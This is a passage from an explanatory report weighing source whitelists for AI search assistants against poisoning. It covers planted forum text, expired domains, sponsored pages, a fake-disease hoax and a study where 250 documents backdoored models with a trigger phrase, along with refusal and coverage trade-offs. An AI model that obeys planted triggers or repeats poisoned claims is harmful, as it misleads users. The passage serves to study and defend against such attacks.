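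The measured loss of quality is very small, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov doubt that these measures would detect a serious loss. They say the grades mostly reflect how well the language model writes up whatever it receives. The diversity measure doesn't fully capture the distinctive content of forum posts, such as informal accounts of personal experience. They tested blocking on only one system, and blocking might do more harm in OmniThink, which retrieves about half as many pages.

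The four grades also don't measure whether the advice is correct. A report on cancelling a contract could score well for depth without mentioning the one trick that customers on Reddit have found to work. A drop of 0.04 is weak evidence for the abstract's claim that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports", though the claim may be true.

The blocking test also provides little evidence about how an attacker would respond. Blocking the eight platforms defeats this attack by definition, because the attack alters only pages on those platforms. The researchers didn't test what would happen if the attacker moved to another forum, a personal blog or a sponsored article. They acknowledge that a fixed list may miss other sites the public can write on and compromised sites of other kinds.

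Co-STORM did not run extra searches to replace the missing pages, so the test did not show the increase in the chance of retrieval assumed in the invented example. A strict whitelist inside the search engine could behave differently, because it would exclude far more than eight domains and replace their pages with results from the remaining ones.

An assistant could screen the text on open platforms instead of blocking them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov estimated that having a language model check every user-written snippet would have added 7 to 11 per cent to the number of model calls, which seems manageable, but they did not estimate how well this check works. They tested screens that use less computation and look for unnatural wording, and these were barely better than guessing. The planted text was more fluent than the genuine comments, so a filter that removed awkward writing would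 have discarded genuine comments and kept the planted text.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Once a list has excluded open forums, an attacker has to get text onto an approved site. One way is to take over the site's domain. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues examined collections of training images that stored only web addresses, so each user had to download the images themselves. Some of the domains had since expired, and anyone could buy them and change what later users downloaded. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two large collections.

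They also studied Wikipedia, which regularly releases downloadable copies of all its articles. Volunteers often undo a malicious edit within minutes, but an edit made just before a copy is taken stays in that copy. Zou and colleagues cite this work for their estimate of how much of Wikipedia an attacker could edit.

These findings are several years old and concern training data, but a whitelist could have the same weaknesses. A domain stays on the list after it is sold, so if a small local newspaper closes and lets its address lapse, whoever buys the address also gets its place on the list. Small outlets make a list more useful for local questions, but they probably carry the most risk. The defence is to check regularly who owns each domain, which is quite practical for the 12,000 sources that NewsGuard's chatbot uses and much harder for millions of image addresses.

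Timed edits matter most for assistants that search saved copies. If an assistant fetches the live page, a quick correction protects almost everyone. But Wikipedia's volunteers don't catch everything quickly. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov mention the "Zhemao hoaxes", hundreds of false articles on Russian history that one editor wrote for the Chinese Wikipedia and that went undiscovered for more than a decade.

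### Renting space on a reputable site

An attacker can also pay for a place on an approved site. Google calls one form of this "site reputation abuse". *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of an outside company's payday loan comparison on a university or news site. The page ranks well because of the domain's reputation with search engines, whatever the page's quality. Marketers call this "parasite SEO" (search engine optimisation). In 2024 one practitioner, Scott Moses, estimated that a placement cost from $600 to more than $2,000, depending on the site's standing.

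A whitelist would probably approve many of the host sites. When Google began enforcing its policy against the practice in May 2024, the coupon sections of CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times stopped ranking, according to Search Engine Land, which Rijo cites. The Wall Street Journal and Forbes avoided enforcement because they had already blocked such sections from search. Coupons are fairly harmless, but a whitelist that approves the whole domain would also let in a sponsored page about a supplement or a loan.

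Google's policy forbids outside content only when a site publishes it mainly to exploit the site's own search ranking. Syndicated news, opinion columns, forums and properly marked affiliate links are acceptable. Human reviewers look at a section's quality, its stated authors, whether it fits the rest of the site, and whether near-identical pages appear elsewhere. If they find a violation, Google demotes only that section. Whoever runs a whitelist would need similar reviewers, because a web address alone doesn't show why a publisher accepted an article.

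Publishers regard many of these deals as ordinary business, and the European Commission took up their complaint. It opened formal proceedings on 13 November 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. The Commission was examining whether Google's policy broke the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law on very large online platforms. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025), the Commission thought the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites and content". Google said it needed the policy to fight spam.

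Google offered changes in May 2026 to avoid a fine of up to 10 per cent of its global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), announced in August, says that from 30 August these penalties no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the offending section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits. The penalties still apply elsewhere.

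The Commission welcomed what it called the "repeal" of the policy and said it would monitor the new rules, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the case had formally ended.

A whitelist could also treat sections of a site separately, approving a newspaper's reporting but not its coupon directory, if the two have separate addresses. But publishers would gain from hiding the boundary between them. If an assistant used by millions of people read only approved sites, a sponsored article on one of those sites would be worth much more. The higher price would deter some attackers but tempt more publishers to sell.

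### An invented disease

Mochizuki and colleagues' classification ranks academic sites among the hardest to write on, but preprint servers are an exception. They host papers that have not been peer reviewed, and posting one is usually free and takes no work beyond writing it.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes a test by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", an invented eye condition supposedly caused by computer screens. The papers contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the authors thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated outright that it was made up.

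By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some people had named the disease in their questions, but others had asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

Nobody else had written about the disease, so questions that named it fell into a data void, and the papers took few resources to produce. A whitelist that included the preprint server could therefore have left manipulation about as easy as it would be through an open forum.

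The experiment can't show how much the preprints influenced the chatbots, because the blog posts on Medium, where anyone can publish, made the same claims. It is also unclear whether the chatbots found the material by searching or had learned it in training. Osmanovic Thunström describes the experiment mainly as a test of training data, and says she hadn't expected preprints, which she calls "academia's sort of tabloids", to carry so much weight. The chatbots were also those available in 2024, and a search today would turn up many articles explaining the hoax.

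Excluding preprint servers would not have been a complete defence. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article on the nursing site Nurse.org, reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their paper. Before the retraction, an assistant restricted to peer-reviewed journals could have found a reference to the disease in an approved source, without the jokes that showed the preprints were fake.

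### What the model learned in training

A whitelist controls only what an assistant fetches, so it doesn't affect what the model has already learned. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, including personal websites and blogs. If that text contained something false, the model may repeat it or rely on it when interpreting an approved page.

A study from October 2025 suggests that a large volume of training text is poor protection against poisoning. Davies and Gal (2025) summarise the study in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their Oxford research group worked with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute to test whether an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the training data, as earlier research had assumed, or only a fixed number of documents.

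The researchers trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each containing a particular phrase followed by gibberish. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after that phrase and behave normally otherwise. According to Anthropic, 100 documents did not reliably work, but 250 did for models of every size. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

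Teaching a model to write gibberish is easier than teaching it a false claim. The trigger phrase was deliberately unusual, so no ordinary documents taught the model to respond to it differently. A false claim about a well-known politician would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages. The models were also much smaller than the ones behind today's assistants. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that attackers' main difficulty is getting their documents into the training data. The study therefore shows that a bigger training set may not make the gibberish attack harder, but not that 250 web pages could make ChatGPT repeat a lie.

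A whitelist could still limit the damage from some hidden triggers. Anthropic suggests that someone might put the trigger phrase on a website, so that a model breaks down when it retrieves the page. With a whitelist, the phrase would have to appear on an approved site or in the user's question. It would not protect against a false belief that needs no trigger.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested a web assistant with a whitelist against attackers who can use the approved sites. Such a test would put the same questions to the same model under open search, reliability weights and a strict whitelist. The attackers would have a fixed budget to spend on any route they chose, at realistic prices. The questions would need to include both obscure and well-covered subjects, and independent graders would record how much the attackers spent per false answer.

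Researchers could simulate most of this without publishing anything false, by altering search results as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov did. For closed products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, only the developers could do this, since outsiders can't alter the search results the assistant receives.

The chance that the assistant retrieves a new sponsored article would be the hardest number to obtain, because altering an existing page doesn't show how a new one would rank. But approved sites already carry plenty of sponsored posts, coupon pages and preprints. Counting how often a whitelisted assistant retrieves those would take little work and do no harm, and the measured rate could replace the invented 0.25.

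## What a whitelist costs in coverage and accuracy

A whitelist applies to every question, including those that nobody is trying to manipulate. Its most obvious drawback for those questions is that it reduces coverage, the share of users' questions that the assistant can answer from its permitted sources. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict. Approved pages should contain fewer errors than the open web, but an assistant that finds no answer in them may guess.

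### Cancer questions in Japan

Japan's National Cancer Center runs a public website called the Cancer Information Service, which medical professionals write and review. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, tested whether a chatbot that reads only this site gives fewer false answers. They built six chatbots by combining GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with each of three sources: the official site, Google's top ten results, or the model's training alone. They instructed each chatbot to say so if it didn't know the answer.

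Each chatbot answered the same 62 questions in Japanese. Half were about topics the official site covers. The researchers drew the other half from common concerns on Yahoo! Answers, where members of the public answer one another, and confirmed that the official site did not cover them. One researcher checked the answers and consulted an experienced physician about ambiguous ones. The researchers counted an answer as false if it contained invented names, incorrect information or unsupported claims that could cause medical harm.

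| Source and model | Answered | Declined | False answers | False share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official site, GPT-4 | 22 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Official site, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 32 | 2 | 7% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 30 | 32 | 8 | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 12 | 14 | 28% |
| Training only, GPT-4 | 62 | 0 | 23 | 37% |
| Training only, GPT-3.5 | 62 | 0 | 25 | 40% |

The paper's abstract gives lower error rates for the Google chatbots, 6 per cent for GPT-4 and 10 per cent for GPT-3.5. Those rates cover only the 31 questions that the official site addresses, and they count refusals as error-free. GPT-4 with Google answered 14 of those questions, and two answers were false, an error rate of 14 per cent among the answers it gave. It answered 16 of the other 31 questions, and six answers were false. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both Google chatbots recommended turkey tail,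 a claim the researchers classed as lacking evidence.

Both official-site chatbots declined all 31 questions that the site doesn't cover. But GPT-4 also declined nine questions that the site does cover, while GPT-3.5 declined only one. Nishisako and colleagues suggest that the software may have failed to find the right pages. Since both models used the same database, GPT-4 was probably also less likely to answer from the pages it found. A longer whitelist would not have restored the answers lost this way.

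The models are now old and the sample is small. Researchers at the organisation that publishes the official site ran the test. They chose an even split between covered and uncovered topics, but a real service would receive a different mix.

### How harmful a wrong answer has to be

Whether fewer false answers make up for more refusals depends on how much harm a false answer does. Let c be the share of questions an assistant answers and e the error rate among its answers. If a correct answer is worth 1, silence 0 and a wrong answer −H, the average score per question is:

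score = c(1 − e) − H × c × e

Suppose the assistant with a whitelist gives fewer wrong answers overall than the open one. It then has the higher score when:

H > [c_open(1 − e_open) − c_list(1 − e_list)] ÷ [c_open × e_open − c_list × e_list]

The threshold is the share of questions on which the whitelist loses users a correct answer, divided by the share on which it prevents a wrong one. In an invented example, an open assistant answers every question and gets 6 per cent wrong, while a restricted one answers 70 per cent and gets none wrong. Out of every 100 questions, the list loses 24 correct answers and prevents six wrong ones. The threshold is therefore (0.94 − 0.70) ÷ 0.06, or 4, which means the list is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

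In medicine, H can be far above 4, because a wrong dose of semaglutide could put someone in hospital. A bad restaurant tip spoils one evening, so it might do about as much harm as a good tip does good, which would put H at about 1. With H at 1, the open assistant scores 0.88 and the restricted one 0.70. H also varies within a field, since a wrong answer about a clinic's opening hours is much less dangerous than one about a dose.

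The same reasoning can apply to a single answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state in advance how confident a model should be before it answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores retrieval systems with a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, under which a system should answer only if it is at least 80 per cent confident. For a penalty of H, the required confidence is H ÷ (H + 1). In the invented case, the open assistant gives 30 more answers per 100 questions than the restricted one, a net gain of 24 correct and six wrong, so 80 per cent of the net gain is correct. An open assistant that could reliably identify the questions it was likely to get wrong could decline only those and do better than either. A whitelist is a cruder rule for an assistant that can't do this.

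In the cancer study, GPT-4 with either source gave 22 answers that weren't false, but with Google it also gave eight false ones. The whitelist therefore caused no net loss of these answers, and the official-site chatbot scores higher for any H above zero. For GPT-3.5, the threshold for H is 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.67. Both calculations count vague answers as correct because the published totals for each chatbot don't separate them.

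The even split of topics affects these thresholds less than one might expect. If the official site had covered only one question in ten, the threshold for GPT-4 would have been about 1.4, which is still low for medical advice. A refusal may also be worth more or less than zero, depending on whether it sends the patient to an advice centre or to a worse website.

### An old archive and a new referendum

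Newer models make fewer mistakes on the open web, which weakens the case for a whitelist. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles in the archive of Evrópuvefur, the University of Iceland's public information service about the EU, and once from the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed most of the answers.

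The reviewers judged that web search answered the question 91.5 per cent of the time and the archive 48.5 per cent. They rated 85 per cent of the web answers and 89 per cent of the archive answers as factually accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On these figures, the break-even value of H is about 4.1. It would be 6.7 if the true error rate were 13 per cent for both. A wrong answer about fishing quotas would have to be quite harmful to justify the archive on accuracy alone.

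The reviewers also flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35 per cent of the web answers, often because it was partisan or an opinion piece. A publicly funded service might reasonably refuse to cite such pages even when the answer is right, and the formula does not account for that.

The archive is also an unusually severe case, because nobody had updated it since 2013. A softer rule, which told the assistant to prefer a list of trusted domains when searching the web, kept the coverage but gave the developers little control. In a separate test, it raised the share of citations to those domains only from 12 to 21 per cent.

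A list can be very narrow and still serve its users if they know what the assistant is for. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, uses only guidance published on the government's own website. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), it answers 88 per cent of questions within its scope, with 90 per cent accuracy. The developers had noticed that it failed to answer ambiguously worded questions, so they had it ask users what they meant. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports the same performance among the first 7,800 people to use it after its release in March 2026.

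The 88 per cent figure excludes questions that government guidance doesn't cover, so it doesn't show what share of all users' questions the assistant can answer. The agency also helped grade its own product, though it graded strictly, counting many incomplete answers as inaccurate. LITRG, a British tax advice group, tested the assistant independently in May 2026. It reported some encouraging results in *New GOV.UK chatbot* but warned that relying on official guidance doesn't make every answer accurate or complete.

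### Fact-checking with the verdict supplied

Political fact-checking seems to offer much stronger evidence for curated sources. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a best score of 0.90 with curated evidence, up from 0.27 without it. The figures come from *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims.

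The American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated each claim on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and the models had to reproduce its rating. The score, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, it combines how often the model was right when it gave that rating with what share of the claims with that rating it identified. It then averages the six results with equal weight, so a model can't score well by giving the most common rating every time.

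The 0.27 score comes from GPT-4o without retrieval, so it doesn't measure performance with open search. GPT-4o's search version scored 0.50 higher, which implies about 0.77, and GPT-4o mini gained 0.35 from search. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page. The relevant comparison for GPT-4o is therefore between roughly 0.77 with open web search and roughly 0.90 with curated evidence.

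Even the 0.90 score is a poor guide to how an ordinary whitelist would perform. The curated collection held a summary of PolitiFact's own article on every claim in the test, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the top six results 98 per cent of the time, so a model could score well by finding the matching claim and copying the verdict. The experiment therefore shows roughly the most that curation can achieve.

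A whitelist of newspapers, journals and government sites would rarely contain such a direct answer. PolitiFact published about 25,000 fact-checks between 2007 and October 2024, or around four a day. Most claims have no published verdict, so an assistant would have to weigh the evidence itself. The open web also had an advantage in this test, because GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46 per cent of its responses. On claims that nobody has checked, the search version would probably score below 0.77 too.

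### Gaps by topic and language

Breaking news is an obvious gap that none of these experiments measured. DeVerna and colleagues say their models might do worse on new claims, where the evidence is incomplete or still changing. The gap lasts only until an approved publisher reports the event if the whitelist is of live domains, or until someone adds a document if the collection is fixed. Coverage can also be poor on older topics. The Icelandic archive left 55 per cent of questions about history unanswered, compared with 59 per cent of questions about positions in the current debate.

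A national list may also omit local facts. In the Japanese study, someone from Sapporo's Kita ward asked which hospital to recommend to a friend with bile duct cancer. GPT-4 found no answer on the official site. GPT-3.5, using the same site, suggested a consultation centre whose staff could help find a suitable hospital. Opening the search to Google didn't help much, since GPT-4 again found nothing and GPT-3.5's only answer was that such hospitals existed. The chatbots without retrieval listed specific hospitals but made up at least one of the names.

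Product advice often depends on people who have used the products for months, and much of it appears on forums that a strict whitelist would exclude. The grades in the Co-STORM blocking test probably did not reflect this loss.

Minority languages have fewer publishers to approve, and a rating firm that works mainly in English may never assess those publishers. Icelandic, for example, has only about 370,000 speakers. Open search doesn't solve the problem, because small languages also have more data voids. The Icelandic service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, in its 287 web answers. Yet the same model cited RÚV 50 times when given the same questions in a slightly different setup. A carefully made Icelandic list might therefore improve some answers by removing weaker pages that compete with RÚV in the results.

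A whitelist's variety may matter more than its size. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) describes a compact collection, drawn from many kinds of source, that matched web search on difficult reasoning tests. These tests mostly cover settled subjects like mathematics and science, so the result is encouraging for a tutoring assistant but is weak evidence for questions about news or restaurants.

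### Where the state controls the press

Whitelists usually favour established newspapers, which is a poor rule in countries where the government tells those newspapers what to print. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) used 530,694 Chinese articles that followed government scripts. Both commercial and Communist Party newspapers had published them. A whitelist that included both kinds of newspaper would give an assistant several apparently separate sources for one official text.

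The study examined training data rather than retrieval. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for passages that closely matched state-coordinated media. They found matches in 1.64 per cent of its Chinese documents, but in up to 24 per cent of those that mentioned particular leaders or institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. An assistant that searches openly could find official wording on ordinary websites even if it blocked state media. A whitelist would exclude those copies unless it included the sites that carried them.

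To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an older model with public weights, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles it answered that China is a democracy. Scripted articles had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, so the shift wasn't simply due to training on more Chinese news.

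The researchers then put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of unlabelled answers, all translated into one language. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models tended to favour the government more in the local language if the press was less free. The same researchers reported in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the pattern also held for GPT-5.5.

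The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and AI companies don't disclose enough about their training data to prove the cause. Waight and colleagues rely on consistent results across the six parts of their study, which make their explanation plausible.

In a country where the government controls the press, a whitelist that includes domestic outlets lets in the government's account, while one that excludes them loses much of the local news. If the assistant then falls back on its training, the same government may have influenced that too. Exile media and foreign broadcasters in the local language would help, though they may have few reporters in the country.

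### When no approved source has the answer

When an assistant's whitelist has nothing on a question, it can refuse or answer from its training without a source. *ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a chatbot that refuses. It works from a single set of diabetes guidelines and replies "Insufficient guideline evidence for this question" if they don't settle the question. The Icelandic service gave a similar reply in 87 per cent of the archive answers that failed to address the question, saying that the archive didn't have enough information.

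Many models are less dependable without such a fixed reply. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on the video game Minecraft, which regularly gains new features whose dates are easy to check. The models could search a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 concerned features that the wiki documented only later, so the correct response was to admit not knowing. On average, the models did so 17.1 per cent of the time without search and 56.4 per cent of the time with one search.

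When a model could request up to two more rounds of search results, its rate of correct refusals fell to 46.4 per cent, while its accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. More searches bring in more pages that are related to the question but don't answer it, and a model may mistake one for an answer. Thakur and colleagues couldn't establish whether the extra pages or the repeated prompting caused the drop. Either could affect a research assistant that keeps searching within a short whitelist.

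Some models denied that the subject existed. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives, and the correct answer is four points. Llama 3.3, without a search, invented a figure of eight. Qwen3, which had searched the old wiki, answered that the game had no such item and that it would therefore give zero. A whitelisted news assistant could make the same mistake about a real event that only an unlisted local paper had reported. Its answer might look well researched, because it would cite reputable pages that didn't mention the event. The test instructions didn't mention that the game might have changed, and adding such a warning might reduce these denials.

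Larger and newer models were not reliably better at admitting ignorance. Training models specifically to do so helped, but it reduced coverage. After such training, one small model's rate of correct refusals rose from 35.7 to 89.3 per cent, but it attempted only 43.6 per cent of the questions it could have answered. Telling a model to decline may not work. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that such instructions fail in small models when the retrieved text is misleading.

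Answering from training restores coverage but brings back the errors the whitelist was meant to prevent. On the 31 cancer questions that the official site didn't cover, GPT-4 without retrieval gave 11 false answers and 20 that weren't false. Letting the official-site chatbot answer those questions from training would have been worthwhile only if a false answer did less than 1.8 times as much harm as a correct one did good (20 ÷ 11). Refusal is better for most questions about cancer treatment. For low-risk questions, the assistant could say that its approved sources don't cover the question and offer to search the open web.

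## Can sources be rated fairly? Evidence from Wikipedia and rating firms

A whitelist cannot be fairer than the judgements behind it. Volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia judge sources in public and have recorded their judgements in the perennial sources list since 2018. Rating firms such as NewsGuard sell their ratings. Raters largely agree on how publishers rank, but they agree much less on the minimum standard a publisher should meet, which a whitelist requires.

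### How Wikipedia rates a source

A rating usually starts when one editor cites a source and another objects. If the same source keeps causing arguments, editors take it to the reliable sources noticeboard, a public discussion page. They may also open a request for comment, a formal discussion that any editor can join. At the end, one or more experienced editors weigh the arguments, instead of simply counting votes, and write a closing judgement. Someone then adds the result to the list, with a short summary and links to the discussions.

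*Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, the list of ratings kept by Wikipedia editors, normally requires either one request for comment or two significant discussions before a source gets an entry. A discussion can count as significant with only two participants. The number of people whose views a rating reflects therefore varies from a handful to a hundred.

| Rating | Instruction to editors |
|---|---|
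| Generally reliable | Usually fit to cite within its own field, though editors still decide how much weight it deserves |
| No consensus | Decide case by case |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid, and never use for information about a living person |
| Deprecated | Generally prohibited, except for uncontroversial statements about the source itself |
| Blacklisted | Links blocked because of persistent abuse, usually spam |

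Wikipedia's software enforces only the lowest ratings. It may warn an editor who cites a deprecated source, but the editor can dismiss the warning. It blocks edits that link to a blacklisted source, unless someone has approved an exception for that link.

Any rating can change, because a newer request for comment can overturn an older one. The list marks a discussion as stale after four calendar years. Editors describe the page as information, not policy, and don't intend it as a list of pre-approved or banned sources. Sanger complains that they treat it as binding anyway. The ratings clearly affect what editors do. In 2023, Baigutanova and colleagues found that once editors had deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median lifespan of a citation to it fell by more than two thirds.

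### What a filter would lose

A developer could copy the list into an assistant's search settings and allow every source with the top rating. This would make a poor whitelist, mainly because the list covers sources people have argued about. The filter would exclude a specialist journal that nobody has questioned, because the journal would have no entry. Wikipedia's editors warn that a source may be missing because it is excellent, because it is terrible or because it covers a niche subject.

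Many ratings also cover only part of what a publisher produces. *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/1*, the list's first alphabetical section, has two entries for the travel site Atlas Obscura. Editors consider its professionally written articles generally reliable, but not its "places" pages, which users can edit. A search tool that accepts URL paths could separate the two if their addresses differ. Editors also consider Anadolu Agency, Turkey's state news agency, unreliable on international politics but haven't agreed about its reliability on general topics, and no URL path would separate the two kinds of coverage. The technology site CNET has different ratings for three periods because its standards fell after a change of owner and again when it began publishing AI-written articles.

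A filter by domain would also reject some reliable reporting from news agencies. Wikipedia editors consider an Associated Press report generally reliable wherever it appears, but the filter would exclude a copy on an unlisted local site.

### The Daily Mail

The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, was the first source that editors deprecated. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, told Press Gazette that editors had argued about the paper since at least early 2015. A request for comment opened in January 2017 and closed on 8 February.

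Supporters of a restriction pointed to the paper's "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication", in the words of the judgement that CNN (2017) quoted. *The Right's War on Wikipedia* (2025), from the blog The Wikipedian, lists some of the stories at issue, including a false report that a Nigerian hotel had sold human meat and baseless claims that Facebook and Wi-Fi cause cancer.

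Opponents replied that the Mail was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source* reports that the closing editors thought supporters had answered the first point by arguing that if the Mail is right about something, a better source should exist too. Their judgement, which an editor quotes in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 280*, was that the Mail is "generally unreliable" and its use is "generally prohibited, especially when other more reliable sources exist".

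People disagreed at once about what this meant. TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth (2017) reported in the Signpost, Wikipedia's newspaper, that some editors objected to the word "ban", which newspapers around the world were using. The judgement didn't contain the word "deprecate" either, and editors were still arguing about that term in 2019. The Times suspected that the editors disliked the Mail's opinions more than its errors. Editors confirmed the decision in 2018 and deprecated the Mail's sister paper, the Mail on Sunday, in 2020.

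The closing editors' reply suits an encyclopedia better than an assistant, because Wikipedia can leave a fact out until a better newspaper reports it. Someone who asks an assistant about this morning's story in the Mail wants an answer today, and an assistant whose whitelist follows the same principle may not give one.

### Fox News

Wikipedia has lowered its rating of Fox News in stages. In 2010 editors judged the network politically biased but generally reliable. In July 2020 a panel of administrators ruled that it was no longer generally reliable on politics and science, because of too many examples of misleading, inaccurate and slanted reporting (Cohen, 2020, *Why Wikipedia Decided to Stop Calling Fox a 'Reliable' Source*). Its rating on other subjects did not change.

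Two years later an editor proposed a further downgrade. The discussion, preserved in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 385*, lasted from 30 July to 22 September 2022. It ran to 637,011 bytes (The Signpost, *Discussion report*, 2022), roughly the length of a novel.

Critics cited fact-checks that Fox had failed, manipulated images, and news stories that blurred into opinion. The proposer argued that Fox had changed, citing reports that it had dismissed digital reporters and staff from its research and fact-checking division. Others argued that an editor had to find a better source to check whether a particular Fox article was sound, and might as well cite that source instead.

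Fox's defenders answered that many of the errors were in headlines, which Wikipedia already treats as unreliable, or on television shows, which the discussion didn't cover. They also said Fox corrected its mistakes and that every news outlet makes some. One editor put Fox on a par with the Daily Mail and another with MSNBC, a left-leaning broadcaster. A third thought no major news outlet deserved to be called generally reliable.

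The rating stayed the same, but the reason for it changed. In 2020 editors had failed to agree whether Fox was reliable. In 2022 they agreed that it was not "generally reliable", but too few wanted to call it generally unreliable. The editor who closed the discussion noted that Wikipedia's guideline gives very little guidance on how accurate a source has to be, and suggested a separate community discussion of that question. People who accept the same list of errors can therefore disagree about the rating. By June 2024, editors had lowered the rating of Fox's politics and science coverage to generally unreliable, so a filter copied in 2022 would have been out of date within two years.

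### The Anti-Defamation League

In May 2024 the list still rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, as generally reliable, with a note that some editors considered it biased on Israel and Palestine. A discussion opened in April eventually drew about 120 editors, whose views ranged from enthusiastic defence of the ADL in every context to outright rejection.

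Critics said the ADL had changed how it counted antisemitic incidents to include pro-Palestinian protests, and that its definition of antisemitism was too broad. The Wikipedian's *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?* says the central question was whether people could still trust the ADL's published work when its leaders tended to blur the line between criticising Israel's policies and denying Israel's right to exist.

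News coverage, such as Elia-Shalev's *ADL faces Wikipedia ban over reliability concerns on Israel and antisemitism*, presented the outcome as a possible ban. Editors had in fact reached three conclusions, and by June 2025 the ADL had three entries on the list:

- On the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including related antisemitism, it is generally unreliable, because editors found that it had repeatedly published false and misleading statements without retracting them.
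- On antisemitism where Israel and Zionism are not involved, editors decide case by case.
- On everything else, including American hate groups, it is generally reliable.

The ADL called the downgrade part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it does not intervene in how editors classify sources.

All three ratings apply to one web domain, so a developer would have to choose between losing the ADL's work on American extremism and allowing its statements about Gaza. The ADL's database of hate symbols is even harder to handle with a whitelist. Editors trust it to confirm that a symbol exists and for straightforward facts about it, but not for details such as the symbol's history. If a user asks what a symbol means and where it came from, an assistant following the editors' judgment could use the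 database only for the meaning. A capable model could probably apply that limit if it received the editors' written summary along with the page, which would make better use of Wikipedia's work than a yes or no for each domain.

### Whether raters agree

Wikipedia's longest disputes concern a few famous publishers, so they make raters seem to disagree more than they generally do. Lin and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news websites and found them very similar, according to *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025). The ratings came from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, Iffy's index of unreliable sites, and lists made by professional fact-checkers and researchers.

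Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings into one score between 0 and 1 for each of 11,520 websites. They first estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones, since the sets covered different sites. Next, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of several measurements that captures the most variation among them. A site that five raters put near the bottom will get a low score even if the sixth never assessed it. If only one or two raters assessed a site, its score is partly a prediction of how the others would have rated it.

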